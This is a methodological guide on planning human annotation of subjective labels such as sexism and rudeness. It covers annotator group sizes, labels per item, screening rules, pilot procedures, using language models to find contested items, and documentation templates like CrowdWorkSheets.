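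Groups of annotators, like individuals, can have the same average rating and still disagree about particular kinds of comment. A team that expects this should recruit enough people to compare the groups on each kind separately.

Some annotators will drop out or fail quality checks, so it is worth recruiting a few extra. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (2024), researchers needed 20 people per group to cover their images once. They recruited 23 for each group and had roughly 19 to 23 left in each after quality checks.

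Equally sized groups can be hard to achieve. In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) aimed for equal numbers of annotators in 12 combinations of age and ethnicity. They recruited 123 people to rate 350 chatbot conversations and removed 19 for poor work. Of the 104 who remained, 49 were in the youngest age band and only 27 in the oldest.

### More items or more annotators per item

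A team that can collect 1,000 labels could label 1,000 comments once each or 50 comments 20 times each. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which is better, mostly because they measured different things.

In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study test sets used to find which of two yes/no classifiers is more accurate. They count a label as correct if most of the annotator population would choose it. They prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. A search of more than four billion combinations of settings suggests that this also holds for small budgets.

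Suppose, for example, that one classifier is 10 percentage points more accurate than the other, and each annotator is right 80% of the time. With single labels, annotators' mistakes shrink the expected gap to 6 points. A majority vote of three is right 89.6% of the time, which raises the gap to 7.9 points, 1.32 times as large. But spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items cuts random error by a factor of about √3, or 1.73. Dorner and Hardt note some exceptions, such as when unlabelled items are expensive or when labelling errors systematically favour the worse classifier.

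Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, also considered cases where the full range of opinion matters. Using simulations based on five sets of real labels, they looked for the smallest number of labels needed to distinguish a model that answered as people do from one with added noise.

When Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, scored the models against the most common label, one or two labels per item worked best in four of the five sets. When they compared the shares of each label, a total of 1,000 labels or fewer was enough in every set, with 40 to 240 labels per item. They therefore recommend more items for testing against the majority label, and more annotators per item, often more than ten, for capturing the range of opinion.

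The advice to use more than ten labels per item shouldn't be a fixed rule. For the D3CODE data, the best result with a budget of 1,000 labels came from 140 labels per item, which covers only seven comments, too few to judge a moderation tool. The simulation treats items as draws from one statistical distribution, so it doesn't account for the need for items to cover different topics and dialects. The best number also depended on the statistical criterion. When Pandita and colleagues sought the narrowest confidence interval rather than the lowest p-value, between one and eight labels per item worked best for comparing shares in the real datasets.

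The total number of labels needed also varies. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) reports a similar analysis of seven datasets. One dataset needed only 200 labels to compare models by average error, with one label per item, while another needed 10,000, with 100 per item.

*Forest vs Tree* treated labels on different items as independent, but in practice the same people label many items. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, tested how much this matters. In a toxicity dataset, the same people had labelled comments in batches of 20. Keeping the batches together raised the number of labels needed from 500 to between 1,000 and 2,500 on most measures. In DICES, the best number of annotators per conversation rose from 40 to 100 on two measures. The figures are uncertain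 because the researchers built large panels by drawing the same annotators repeatedly.

The number of annotators needed for training data also depends on the purpose. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, trained models on sentence pairs that each had 100 labels, using from three to all 100 labels per pair. The table shows the improvement over majority-label training for each number of labels, as a percentage of the improvement with all 100.

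| Labels per item | Predicting the share of each label | Predicting which items divide people |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 81% | 51% |
| 10 | 91% | 74% |
| 20 | 94% | 89% |
| 50 | 98% | 98% |

About ten labels are enough for the first purpose and 20 to 50 for the second. Kohli used the same items throughout, so the experiment can't show whether the money would have been better spent on more items.

Extra labels can quickly become less useful. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used some annotators' labels of emotions in conversations to predict another annotator's label for the same utterance. The second label improved the predictions only 32% to 38% as much as the first. In the image-labelling simulations in *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026), the gains in agreement slowed beyond roughly six to eight annotators.

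*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) recommends giving more annotators to items likely to divide opinion and fewer to clear ones. However, the study's models for predicting disagreement often underestimated it on items where annotators took opposing sides, so a team that relied on predictions alone would miss some of the most contested items.

For the sexism tool, a team that can collect 3,000 labels might label 1,500 comments once each and another 75 comments 20 times each. For those 75, it could choose 50 comments that it expects annotators to disagree about, such as comments about modest dress, and pick the other 25 at random to find disagreements it didn't expect.

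### Caps on labels per person

Fleisig and colleagues point out that many crowdsourcing projects set no limit on how much one person can label, so the data may mostly reflect the opinions of the most prolific annotators. Suppose ten of 100 annotators supply half the labels, divided equally among them, and the other 90 supply equal shares of the rest. One way to calculate the effective number of annotators is to square each person's share of all the labels, add up the squares and divide 1 by the total. Here the result is 36, so the dataset is about as exposed to individual quirks as one in which 36 people did equal amounts of labelling.

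To cap the number of labels each person gives, the team can divide the total number of labels by the smallest number of people it would accept. If it needs 10,000 labels from at least 200 people, nobody should give more than 50. The team should also set a cap within each group, since one person could otherwise supply most of a small group's labels.

If the cap on labels per annotator is very low, more people have to learn the guidelines, and the team may not see enough of anyone's labels to tell a consistent view from a mistake. Prescriptive projects can usually allow a higher cap because they train annotators to apply the same rules. Even so, a strict or lenient annotator can shift many labels if the rules leave room for judgement.

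### Screening without removing minority views

Teams need to exclude people who click at random, and they commonly do this by removing annotators who often disagree with the others. Suppose a team requires 75% agreement with the majority on 100 comments, of which the majority considers 80 inoffensive. A careful dialect speaker who reads 30 of the comments differently agrees on only 70 and is removed. A careless worker who marks everything "not offensive" agrees on 80 and is kept.

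Screening annotators by agreement makes sense when they are supposed to apply the designers' judgement, but it defeats the purpose of descriptive annotation. It can also discourage honest answers if annotators lose pay for disagreeing. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites a survey in which 94% of crowdworkers had had work that was rejected or unpaid.

Control items are safer. Fleisig and colleagues recommend clear-cut examples on which the team is willing to assume that nobody could reasonably disagree. But a comment that seems clear to the team may contain an idiom that some annotators read differently. Suppose careful annotators miss 5% of control items on average, but members of one group miss 15% because of such idioms. With five control items, a strict rule would do much more damage than one that allows a mistake:

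| Rule | Careful annotators removed at a 5% miss rate | Careful annotators removed at a 15% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| All five correct | 23% | 56% |
| At least four correct | 2% | 16% |

Allowing one mistake helps, but the better remedy is to have members of each group check the control items beforehand and replace any they dispute.

Teams can also look for suspicious behaviour. Aroyo and colleagues removed people who worked unusually fast or gave every conversation the same label. Identical answers are suspicious in a set with many clearly harmful conversations, but they could be honest in one where nearly everything is harmless. Teams can show an annotator the same item twice to test consistency without assuming a correct answer.

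A qualification task can check, before people start, that they understand the guidelines and read the language well. But if it includes disputed items, only people who share the team's opinions will pass. *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* avoided this by omitting ambiguous examples about the identity groups it studied. The recruiting company then selected the highest scorers. Ranking people can exclude competent annotators over one or two answers, so a fixed pass mark would be gentler.

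No screening rule is perfect, so the team should count how many people its rule removes from each group and look into any large differences. The team should also keep the labels from the people it removes. Rastogi and colleagues excluded people who failed attention checks from their main results but left their labels in the published dataset, so other researchers can test whether the exclusions affect the results.

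### The case against targeted recruitment

Recruiting members of a minority for what they know can be extractive, because a company may use their knowledge to improve a product and give them little in return. Low pay is part of the problem. *CrowdWorkSheets* cites estimates that the median crowdworker earns about $2 an hour. Rastogi and colleagues paid much more, $22.50 for a session that took 37 minutes on average, but fair pay alone doesn't give annotators any say in how a company uses their labels.

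Targeted recruitment also puts annotators at risk of being identified before labelling begins, because a list of annotators from a persecuted group is dangerous even if the team never publishes it. Some people will also prefer not to disclose which groups they belong to. In the safety study described in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023), 44 annotators did not report their race or ethnicity in an optional survey. A recruiting company can withhold names from the team, but the company will still have the list.

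Fleisig and colleagues suggest three ways to reduce these harms: methods that learn from fewer labels, privacy-preserving machine learning, and community control of data, as in the movement for indigenous data sovereignty. Learning from fewer labels would reduce the work asked of a small group. Privacy-preserving training can limit what a model reveals about annotators, but it can't protect a recruitment list. Community control responds most directly to the charge of extraction, because a community that controls its data can refuse a harmful use. But building the necessary relationships takes time, and Fleisig and colleagues warn that researchers are under pressure to collect data quickly.

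The main argument for targeted recruitment is that a system will moderate a group's comments even if none of its members labelled the data, and the labels may then come from people who misread those comments. That justifies inviting members to take part, but not putting them in danger. If the team can't recruit them safely, it should state that the labels don't represent their views and avoid using the system to moderate their comments without review by someone who understands them.

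## Testing the task on a small sample

By now the team has draft guidelines and a list of suspected problems. A pilot, or small trial of the labelling task, shows which of these problems cause annotators to disagree. It usually also reveals a few that nobody suspected.

Ke, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?*, describe a pilot that other teams could copy. They used ten professional annotators to build seven datasets, on subjects ranging from medical privacy to online shopping. All ten first labelled about 50 items from each dataset. The researchers looked for disagreements caused by the guidelines, collected the annotators' questions, gave everyone the same answers and revised the guidelines. They then began the main labelling, with 1,500 items per dataset and five annotators per item. Annotation cost $4,078 in total.

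Agreement still varied widely afterwards. Fleiss' kappa was 0.84 for sorting billing records into 31 categories but only 0.39 for a yes/no question about the privacy of medical information. Ke and colleagues attribute the remaining disagreement to the difficulty of the tasks. That may be right, but annotators can also misunderstand a rule without realising it, and so not ask about it. A second pilot with new items would help distinguish these explanations.

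### The procedure

1. **Draw about 50 items.** Take most of them at random and add some that the team expects to cause trouble. Keep a note of which are which, because only the random items show how common a problem is.
2. **Label independently.** Every annotator labels every item without discussing it. The pilot should use the screen layout planned for the main labelling, since layout affects labels, and should include people from each group whose readings may differ.
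3. **Collect reasons.** Once the labels are in, ask annotators to explain their answers to the items that divided them, in a sentence each. Include a few items on which they agreed, in case they agreed for different reasons.
4. **Sort each disagreement by cause**, using the reasons.
5. **Revise** the guidelines, the labels or the context.
6. **Repeat with new items.** Annotators who have discussed an item will remember what they decided, so their second answers to it say little about the new wording.
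7. **Stop when clearer wording no longer helps.**

Fifty items are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a problem affects one item in 20, the chance that it appears at least once among 50 random items is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. If it affects one item in 50, the chance is only 64%, although a dataset of 1,500 items would contain about 30 such cases.

Annotators' reasons are the best guide to the cause of a disagreement:

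| What the reasons show | What to do |
|---|---|
| Annotators applied different rules, or drew a line in different places without meaning to | Rewrite the rule and add an example on each side of the line |
| They guessed different facts about the speaker or situation | Supply the fact, or state what to assume |
| Some of them knew a word, gesture or custom that others did not | Explain it, or send such items to people who know it |
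| They understood the item and the rule in the same way but judged it differently | Accept both labels if they are within the bounds; otherwise the team must choose |
| Somebody misread the item or pressed the wrong button | Correct the label, and change the screen if it keeps happening |

Suppose ten annotators test the guidelines for the sexism tool on 50 comments and disagree on 16. Six of these comments quote a sexist remark in order to condemn it, and some annotators judged the quotation while others judged the writer. Three contain a dialect word that most of the annotators didn't know. Four advise women to dress modestly, and the team has already decided to accept either label for those. Two of the disagreements were slips, and nobody can explain the last one. The team adds a rule to judge what the writer is saying, gives two examples, and explains the dialect word.

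In the next round, the annotators disagree on 10 of 50 new comments. With samples this small, the fall from 16 could easily be luck. The comments the new rule was meant to fix are more informative. If the annotators disagreed on six of seven comments with quotations in the first round and only one of eight in the second, the rule is probably working. If most of the remaining disagreements are about modest dress, further rewriting won't remove them unless the team changes its mind about what to accept.

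A team can raise agreement by telling annotators to answer "no" whenever they are unsure. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* warns against this because the labels may no longer measure what the team intended.

#### A test with new annotators

People who took part in several rounds of discussion may know rules that were never written into the guidelines. The team can check for this by giving the final version to two people who took no part in the discussions.

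*Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses such a pair to estimate how many of a language model's errors come from the task. On an ordered scale, it treats a label one step from the reference label as a dispute about a boundary, and a label two or more steps away as a misunderstanding of the concept. This is a quick way to decide which disagreements to look at first, but a large gap can also come from a strong difference of opinion.

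Their estimate of the task's share of the errors is less convincing. If the new annotators are one step off on 10% of items and the model on 30%, the formula attributes 10/(10 + 30), or a quarter, of the model's one-step errors to the task. If both were off on 10%, it would attribute half to the task, even though the task might explain all of them. It seems safer to report the two error rates side by side.

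### Do language models disagree about the same texts as people?

A team can't ask ten people to label thousands of items just to find the difficult ones. Language models could find them cheaply, provided that their labels differ on the same items where people's labels differ.

For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean took one yes/no question from each of 14 published political-science studies, such as whether a speech presents climate change as a security threat or whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. For each question, they drew 100 texts at random from the original study's material. The three researchers, all PhD students, labelled the 1,400 texts separately, without training or discussion. Thirteen language models, ranging from Mistral 7B (2024) to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 (2026), labelled the same texts with the same guidelines.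 The researchers also recruited 165 crowd workers in the United States, most of whom labelled 20 texts for one of the 14 questions.

Agreement among the three coders ranged from an alpha of 0.87 for attacks on opponents to −0.02 for emotional language in parliament. The researchers therefore divided the tasks into seven with higher agreement and seven with lower.

They measured disagreement among the models with Gini impurity. If *p* is the share of models that answer yes to a text, its Gini impurity is

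2*p*(1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split equally. With 13 models, it is 0.14 when one model disagrees with the rest and 0.26 when two do.

| Average disagreement among models | Texts on which all three coders agreed | Texts on which the coders split |
|---|---|---|
| Seven tasks with higher human agreement | 0.075 | 0.250 |
| Seven tasks with lower human agreement | 0.085 | 0.239 |

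Models also matched individual coders less often on these texts. In the more reliable tasks, models matched the third coder 89% of the time when the other two agreed and 66% when they disagreed. In the less reliable tasks, the rates were 81% and 65%.

The crowd workers also disagreed more about the texts that divided the models. Each task's 20 texts were the ten that most divided the models and the ten that divided them least. The Gini impurity of the workers' labels averaged 0.38 for the contested texts and 0.24 for the others. Expertise didn't seem to resolve the disagreement. Five specialists labelled texts chosen in the same way from two of the tasks, and they agreed with each other only 60% of the time on texts that divided the models, compared with 93% on texts that the models agreed about.

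Overall, every model except Mistral 7B agreed with the coders about as well as the coders agreed with each other. In the more reliable tasks, alpha averaged 0.61 between coders and from 0.47 to 0.64 between coders and the other 12 models. In the less reliable tasks, it averaged 0.28 between coders and from 0.29 to 0.44 between coders and those models. A trained team might have set a higher standard. On the 20-text samples, crowd workers agreed with the coders less than the models did, with an average alpha of 0.20 compared with 0.33.

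Nakamura and colleagues had written most of these guidelines from descriptions in the published articles, with help from GPT-5.5, so vague guidelines could have caused much of the disagreement. But the pattern also appeared in three further studies for which they had detailed guidelines from other researchers. In the two studies where they could also compare the models with the original coders, the models disagreed more on texts the coders had disagreed on, although in one the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057).

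### How much did clearer guidelines help?

In one of the least reliable tasks, three coders read advice that officials gave to American leaders during Cold War crises and decided whether each text was mainly about an adversary's politics or about military matters. With revised guidelines, alpha among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several models reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the coders, but two of the smallest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, did worse than before.

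This is weak evidence about guidelines in general. It comes from one task, and the coders were the paper's authors, one of whom had written the revision. They also relabelled the same 100 texts, so they may have remembered some of them or had more practice.

The crowd workers provide a fairer test, because the researchers randomly assigned ten of them to the original guidelines and twelve to the revised ones. Both groups labelled the same 20 texts. Disagreement among the workers, measured by Gini impurity, was 0.42 with the original guidelines and 0.29 with the revised ones, a significant difference. The workers agreed with the authors 60% of the time with the original guidelines and 66% with the revised ones, a difference that could be due to chance. The revision made workers more consistent with each other, but whether it brought them closer to what the authors meant is less clear.

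The paper says the new version has clearer definitions and rules, but as printed, the two versions have almost the same rules. The main change is four added worked examples, two political and two military. If the workers saw these printed versions, the examples probably made most of the difference. Adding a few examples is an easy revision to try first.

### Choosing items for people to review

Researchers were trying to predict disagreement well before current language models. *Predicting worker disagreement for more effective crowd labeling* (Gezici, 2018) proposed training a predictor on a small set of labelled documents, then using it to choose which documents to check for ambiguity before paying workers to label them. The test case was tweet sentiment.

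*Everyone's Voice Matters*, a later paper by Wan, Kim and Kang, added annotators' demographic details. Using the text alone, their model predicted whether any annotator would dissent with an F1 ranging from 0.75 on one dataset to 0 on two others. Demographic details improved the predictions where they were available. They also gave the model the same text with 28 invented combinations of gender and ethnicity. They took the text itself to be controversial if the predicted disagreement hardly changed, and attributed the disagreement to the choice of annotators if it changed a lot. But this test only shows what the model has learned about such profiles, not how real people with those characteristics would answer.

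These methods need existing labels to learn from, but with current language models a team can begin with only its guidelines. Nakamura and colleagues recommend that people first label a small random sample and fix the obvious faults. Several models then label further items, and people review the ones on which the models disagree. The team should leave out any model that agrees with people much less than people agree with each other, because its disagreements may only be due to its inability to follow the instructions.

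Having the models apply the guidelines helps because general features of a text predict disagreement poorly. Nakamura and colleagues tested six features, including length, rare words, negation and unclear pronouns. Only length was significantly associated with disagreement among the coders, and no feature was significantly associated with disagreement among the models. What makes a text difficult often depends on the label. For example, an MP's routine thanks to a colleague are easy to understand, but it isn't obvious whether they count as emotional language.

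Running one model several times is a less dependable substitute for using different models. Seven models labelled every text ten times, with settings that allowed their answers to vary. GPT-OSS-20B changed its answer at least once on 41% of the texts that divided the coders and 11% of the others. Four of the seven models showed no clear difference between the two kinds of text.

#### What the models may miss

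If none of the models knows what a gesture or phrase means in a particular community, they may all agree on the same wrong label. The students who labelled the Chicago tweets had the same problem with hand signs.

The results for political texts don't show how often this happens. The crowd workers were native English speakers in the United States, and the study did not compare cultural groups. A team should therefore also review a random sample of items and ask members of the relevant communities to pick others for review.

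The team can also use the random items to correct its estimate of how much material is ambiguous. Suppose the models disagree on 12% of 5,000 comments. Reviewers check a random 200 and find 40 ambiguous, or 20%, while the models disagreed on 25 of them, or 12.5%. The models' figure is 7.5 percentage points too low in this sample, so a better estimate for the whole collection is 12% + 7.5% = 19.5%. Nakamura and colleagues use this kind of correction when they calculate a range for the share of texts with a given label. The correction works only if the reviewers can recognise the ambiguity.

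### Repeating items

When two annotators disagree in a pilot, they may hold different views, or one of them may be answering inconsistently. The team can check by showing annotators some of the same items again later.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items in the main labelling, with at least 20 other items in between and preferably in a different session. They suggest at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. In a pilot of 50 items, meeting that minimum means showing each annotator about a third of the items again.

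Suppose annotators answer yes or no, contradict themselves on 20% of repeated items, and disagree with each other on 30% of items. Some answers are slips, which differ from the annotator's usual view. If slips are independent and equally common for every annotator and item, we can estimate how often two annotators' usual views differ.

Two people with the same view give different answers only if exactly one of them slips. That happens as often as one person contradicts themselves, which is 20% of the time. Two people with different views give different answers unless exactly one of them slips, so they disagree 80% of the time. If *v* is the share of pairs with different views, then

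0.30 = 0.20(1 − *v*) + 0.80*v*

*v* = (0.30 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.40) ≈ 0.17

About 17% of pairs hold different views. Out of 1,000 comparisons between two annotators, 300 would disagree. About 133 of these disagreements would come from different views and 167 from slips, so more than half would be unstable.

The result can be very different in a real project. Bazaid and Zubiaga's three annotators per dialect split on 34.1% of comments. Two of the three pairs disagree in each split, so two annotators disagreed on about 22.7% of comments on average. Annotators contradicted themselves on only 6.6% of repeated comments. The same formula gives (0.227 − 0.066) / (1 − 0.132), so about 19% of pairs held different views, which accounts for roughly three quarters of the visible disagreement. This fits the suggestion that the annotators had different thresholds for sexism.

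The formula is only a rough guide, for several reasons:

- **Slips may be more common on difficult items.** Suppose that on half of the items, people contradict themselves 5% of the time and each other 10% of the time, while on the other half the figures are 35% and 50%. The overall averages are still 20% and 30%. But the formula gives 6% for the easy items and 50% for the difficult ones, for an average of 28% instead of 17%.
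- **People may remember their first answer.** They will then seem more consistent than they are, and the formula will overestimate lasting differences. If the true rate of self-contradiction were 25%, only 10% of pairs would hold different views.
- **Small samples give uncertain rates.** With 20 repeats, one annotator's rate of 20% could plausibly be anything from 2% to 38%. Ten annotators with 20 repeats each narrow this to about 14% to 26% for the group, but the estimate of lasting differences would still range from about 9% to 22%.
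- **The calculation assumes two labels.** With three or more, two people who share a view can both slip and still disagree, by slipping to different labels, so the team needs a fuller statistical model.

### Separating the parts of a label

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, set out such a model. They borrow from survey research, which has long treated an answer as a combination of what a person thinks and various kinds of error. In their framework, the label that annotator *i* gives item *j* on occasion *t* depends on five things:

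| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| μⱼ | The shared interpretation of the item | Most people consider the comment an insult |
| δᵢⱼ | A lasting difference in how this annotator interprets this item | One annotator always takes it as a joke |
| βⱼ | The difficulty of the item for everyone | The comment is cut off halfway |
| ρᵢ | The annotator's general tendency across items | One annotator often misses sarcasm |
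| σᵢⱼₜ | Momentary noise | The annotator is tired |

If every annotator labels every item once, the team can estimate which items are difficult and which annotators are strict. But it can't tell a lasting difference of interpretation from momentary noise, because both appear as one unexpected label. The team can separate them by having each annotator label some items more than once.

Chew and colleagues tried the framework on 500 sentence pairs from a natural language inference dataset. Four annotators had labelled the pairs and explained their labels. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, including their own, without knowing who had written it. They accepted most of them. The researchers then estimated how much the acceptance rate varied with four things:

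| Source of variation | Variance |
|---|---|
| Who was judging | 1.16 |
| The item | 0.94 |
| The particular pairing of judge and labeller | 0.23 |
| Who had written the label | 0.02 |

Chew and colleagues conclude that the task fits a model of individual interpretations better than one of a single shared truth, but the evidence looks more mixed. By their own test, individual interpretations should produce much more variance from labellers and particular pairings than from items, yet items contributed nearly four times as much as those two sources combined. Differences in how strict the judges were contributed the most variance, and four judges are too few to estimate that contribution well. They also point out that two annotators may accept each other's labels because they use the same shortcut, not because they share a considered view.

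A team can't estimate all five parts reliably from a small pilot, but it can still use the distinction to plan the main labelling. If the same items confuse all the annotators, the team should revise the items and instructions. If annotators disagree with each other but each answers consistently, the team should expect those differences in the main labelling and keep the individual labels.

### Should a team remove inconsistent annotators?

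Some answers don't seem to reflect any settled opinion. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, an annotator rated a chatbot's ordinary reply to "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. People also form opinions on the spot, based on what they happen to notice. Another annotator gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

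Removing annotators who answer inconsistently can change the labels. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this with ratings of how harmful various prompts are, on a scale from 0 to 100. They kept the more consistent half of the annotators, simulated panels of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of a panel rated it above the midpoint. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. The consistent half also rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average.

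The 18.6% figure may combine two comparisons from the paper's appendix, which counts 17 flipped prompts when the panels came from the consistent half and 11 when they came from the inconsistent half. If so, removing inconsistent annotators changed fewer labels than the figure suggests.

The test also defined "inconsistent" unusually, because the annotators did not rate the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of that person's ratings. Someone who carefully distinguishes a harmless question about privacy from a dangerous one could therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who objects to the whole subject would count as consistent. Removing the first person would make the labels stricter but not necessarily more reliable.

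A safer approach is to repeat items exactly, look at why an annotator's answers changed, and compare the results with and without that annotator's labels. If several annotators change their answers to the same item, the problem is probably with the item or the question.

Annotators who answer repeated items with perfect consistency may still be interpreting the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that people who understand "helpful" differently could each repeat their own answers every time. The formula for repeated items would count them as holding different views, even though they might agree completely about which reply is the most informative.

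The team can check whether annotators understand a label the same way by asking them to explain it in their own words, or by having them all rate a reply that is accurate but cold. If one person rates the reply highly for accuracy and another marks it down for tone, they are judging different qualities.

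## Writing the record before labelling starts

By this stage a team has decided which disagreements to accept, how to word the question, whom to recruit and which labels to throw out. The advance record is a single document containing these decisions, the reasons for them and the disagreements the team expects. The reasons are included because people forget them quickly. For example, nobody can now explain how the reviewers of the Arabic posts about "anxiety" settled 489 disagreements.

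The team should write a first version of the record before the pilot. Otherwise it will be tempted to record the pilot's results as something it had expected.

### Existing templates

Researchers have proposed several templates for documenting datasets. They mostly describe finished datasets, but a team can answer many of the questions early.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet describing its characteristics and recommended uses. It advises dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they notice problems early, and to answer each group of questions at the relevant stage, which means they answer the labelling questions after labelling. Apart from a space for comments, that group has only three questions: what labelling or cleaning the team did, whether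 it saved the original data, and whether its software is available. None of them concerns disagreement. A team that follows the template may mention disagreement under "errors, sources of noise, or redundancies", which is how the older view would have classified it.

Data statements are a similar template for language data, modelled on the way medical and social researchers describe the participants in their studies. The original long form had nine parts, including why the creators chose the texts, which variety of a language the texts contain, and who the speakers are. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024), in *Data Statements*, revised the form after an online workshop in which 38 practitioners from 16 countries worked with 29 datasets. A data statement helps readers judge how far results might apply to other people and texts. A team could use one to record that its annotators came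 from Kenya, but the form has no obvious place for what the team expected those annotators to disagree about.

*CrowdWorkSheets* comes closest to an advance record. Its 25 questions include what is subjective about the task, what the team assumes about annotators, how it chose the wording, whether some perspectives should be privileged, and whether some would be harmful to include. Many of the questions are in the past tense, but a team can easily rewrite them in the future tense. It can then answer about 18 of the 25 in full before the main labelling, and another three in part.

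| Template | What a team can answer before labelling | What it can answer only afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| *CrowdWorkSheets* | Subjective aspects, assumptions, instructions, risks to annotators, perspectives to favour or exclude, platform, pay, and whether it will release individual labels | Who took part, whether the platform supplied the right people, and how and why annotators disagreed |
| Data statements | Why it chose the texts and which language varieties they contain | The backgrounds of the people who labelled them |
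| Datasheets | Purpose, funding, source of the items, sampling method and ethical review | Errors in the labels, and the cleaning it carried out |

Even *CrowdWorkSheets* has no question about how many people label each item. Fleisig and colleagues recommend documenting the number of annotators, any restrictions on who could take part, how many items each person labelled, and how the team filtered annotators. They also recommend describing the limits set on acceptable labels and the reasons for discarding data. A team can decide all of this in advance and add the actual figures later.

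*Total Error Sheets for Datasets (TES-D)* (2023) organises its questions by the errors that can arise at each step of collecting data from online platforms. It includes a completed sheet for a dataset about sexism, but that dataset dates from 2021, so the sheet describes decisions people had already made.

### The case study of 20,000 tweets

*CrowdWorkSheets* includes a completed example in which a team labels 20,000 English tweets on a four-point toxicity scale for researchers who study content moderation. The team defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or likely to make someone leave a discussion, and deliberately leaves some room for interpretation. Team members label 50 tweets each, run several small pilots, and choose the wording that causes the least reported confusion.

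The project is hypothetical. Its results, such as a kappa of 0.25 and the removal of 12% of the data, only illustrate what an answer might look like, so we can't use them to judge whether completing the sheet led to better labels.

The imaginary team excludes some views on purpose. It doesn't want annotators who take part in hateful online communities, so it picks several tweets that its members consider unambiguously toxic and removes anyone who labels them differently. Writing this down is useful because critics can then object to it. But the test doesn't identify these people well. Someone from a hateful community may pass because they know which tweets other people call toxic, while someone else may fail because they mistake an insult for a joke between friends. The completed sheet also doesn't state how many people the test removed or which groups they belonged to.

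The team recruits only people with some experience of online harassment, and expects them to be more likely than others to label tweets as toxic. The prediction is sensible, but the team can't test it without a comparison group. A smaller group of annotators without this experience would have been enough for a rough check.

The sheet describes the team's quality checks but doesn't say how much an annotator's rating of a repeated tweet can change before it counts as wrong. Each batch of 40 tweets contains five checks: one attention question, two repeated tweets, and two tweets with an answer the team considers obvious. The team discards any batch with two or more wrong answers. Suppose a careful annotator changes their rating of a repeated tweet 30% of the time, usually by one point. If any change counts as wrong, the team will discard 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of careful annotators' batches because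 of the two repeats alone. If the team allows a one-point change, it will discard very few.

The team releases every individual answer with broad demographic details, but keeps no link between annotators and their answers. This protects privacy, but annotators can't withdraw their data later and researchers can't tell which labels came from the same person. The team could have given each annotator a random code and kept no list of names. Annotators could then quote their code to withdraw, and researchers could group labels by annotator. However, a long series of labels under one code would make its owner slightly easier to identify.

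### A form with one row per expected difference

In a long questionnaire, it is easy to mention a likely disagreement in one answer and forget it in the next. A table with one row for each way annotators are expected to differ is more compact. Each row lists the difference, the reason to expect it, whether to keep or remove it, the design choice that does so, the data to collect, and a result that would show the expectation was wrong.

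A short introduction above the table covers what applies to the whole project. Here is one for an **invented project**, in which English speakers in India, Nigeria and the United States rate how rude a chatbot's replies are:

- **Purpose:** to learn how rude users in each country find the chatbot, so that the company can adjust its tone there.
- **Question:** "How rude is this reply to the user?", from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("extremely").
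- **Annotators:** 60 per country, each rating 50 of the 600 replies. Every reply gets five ratings from each country.
- **Bounds:** any rating is acceptable unless the reply directly insults the user. A rating of 1 for such a reply goes to a reviewer as a possible mistake.
- **Results:** we report the average and spread for each country and keep every individual rating.

The team expects five differences. Everything in this table is invented too, apart from the meaning of the Indian English phrase.

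| Difference | Reason to expect it | Keep or remove? | Design choice | Data to collect | What would show we were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Rude" may mean disrespectful, or just unhelpful | A polite refusal can still annoy people | Remove | Define "rude" as disrespectful, give examples, and ask about helpfulness separately | Both ratings | In the pilot, ratings of polite refusals vary as much with the definition as without it |
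| A short reply may seem rude on its own | Annotators will imagine different conversations | Remove | Show the whole conversation | What each annotator saw | In the pilot, ratings of short replies vary as much with the conversation as without it |
| Americans may hear "Kindly do the needful" as an order | In Indian English, it is a routine request to do what is necessary | Keep | Write 40 replies in two versions, with and without the phrase, and show each annotator only one | Country, dialects read easily, and "I don't understand" answers | The phrase changes Indian and American ratings by about the same amount |
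| Nigerians and Americans may differ over replies that bluntly correct the user | Reviewers from the two countries disagreed about several of them | Keep | Recruit equal groups and give them the same screen | Country | The 95% interval for the difference in average ratings lies between −0.3 and +0.3 |
| Some people may find nearly everything ruder than others do | Individuals usually differ more than countries | Keep | Show each annotator 15 replies again in a second session | An anonymous code, and both ratings | Annotators differ from each other no more than from their own earlier ratings |

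The first two rows need a pilot in which half of the annotators get the definition or the conversation and half don't. If the definition doesn't reduce disagreement over polite refusals, annotators may have already understood "rude" in the same way, or the definition may be unclear. Their written reasons should show which explanation is right.

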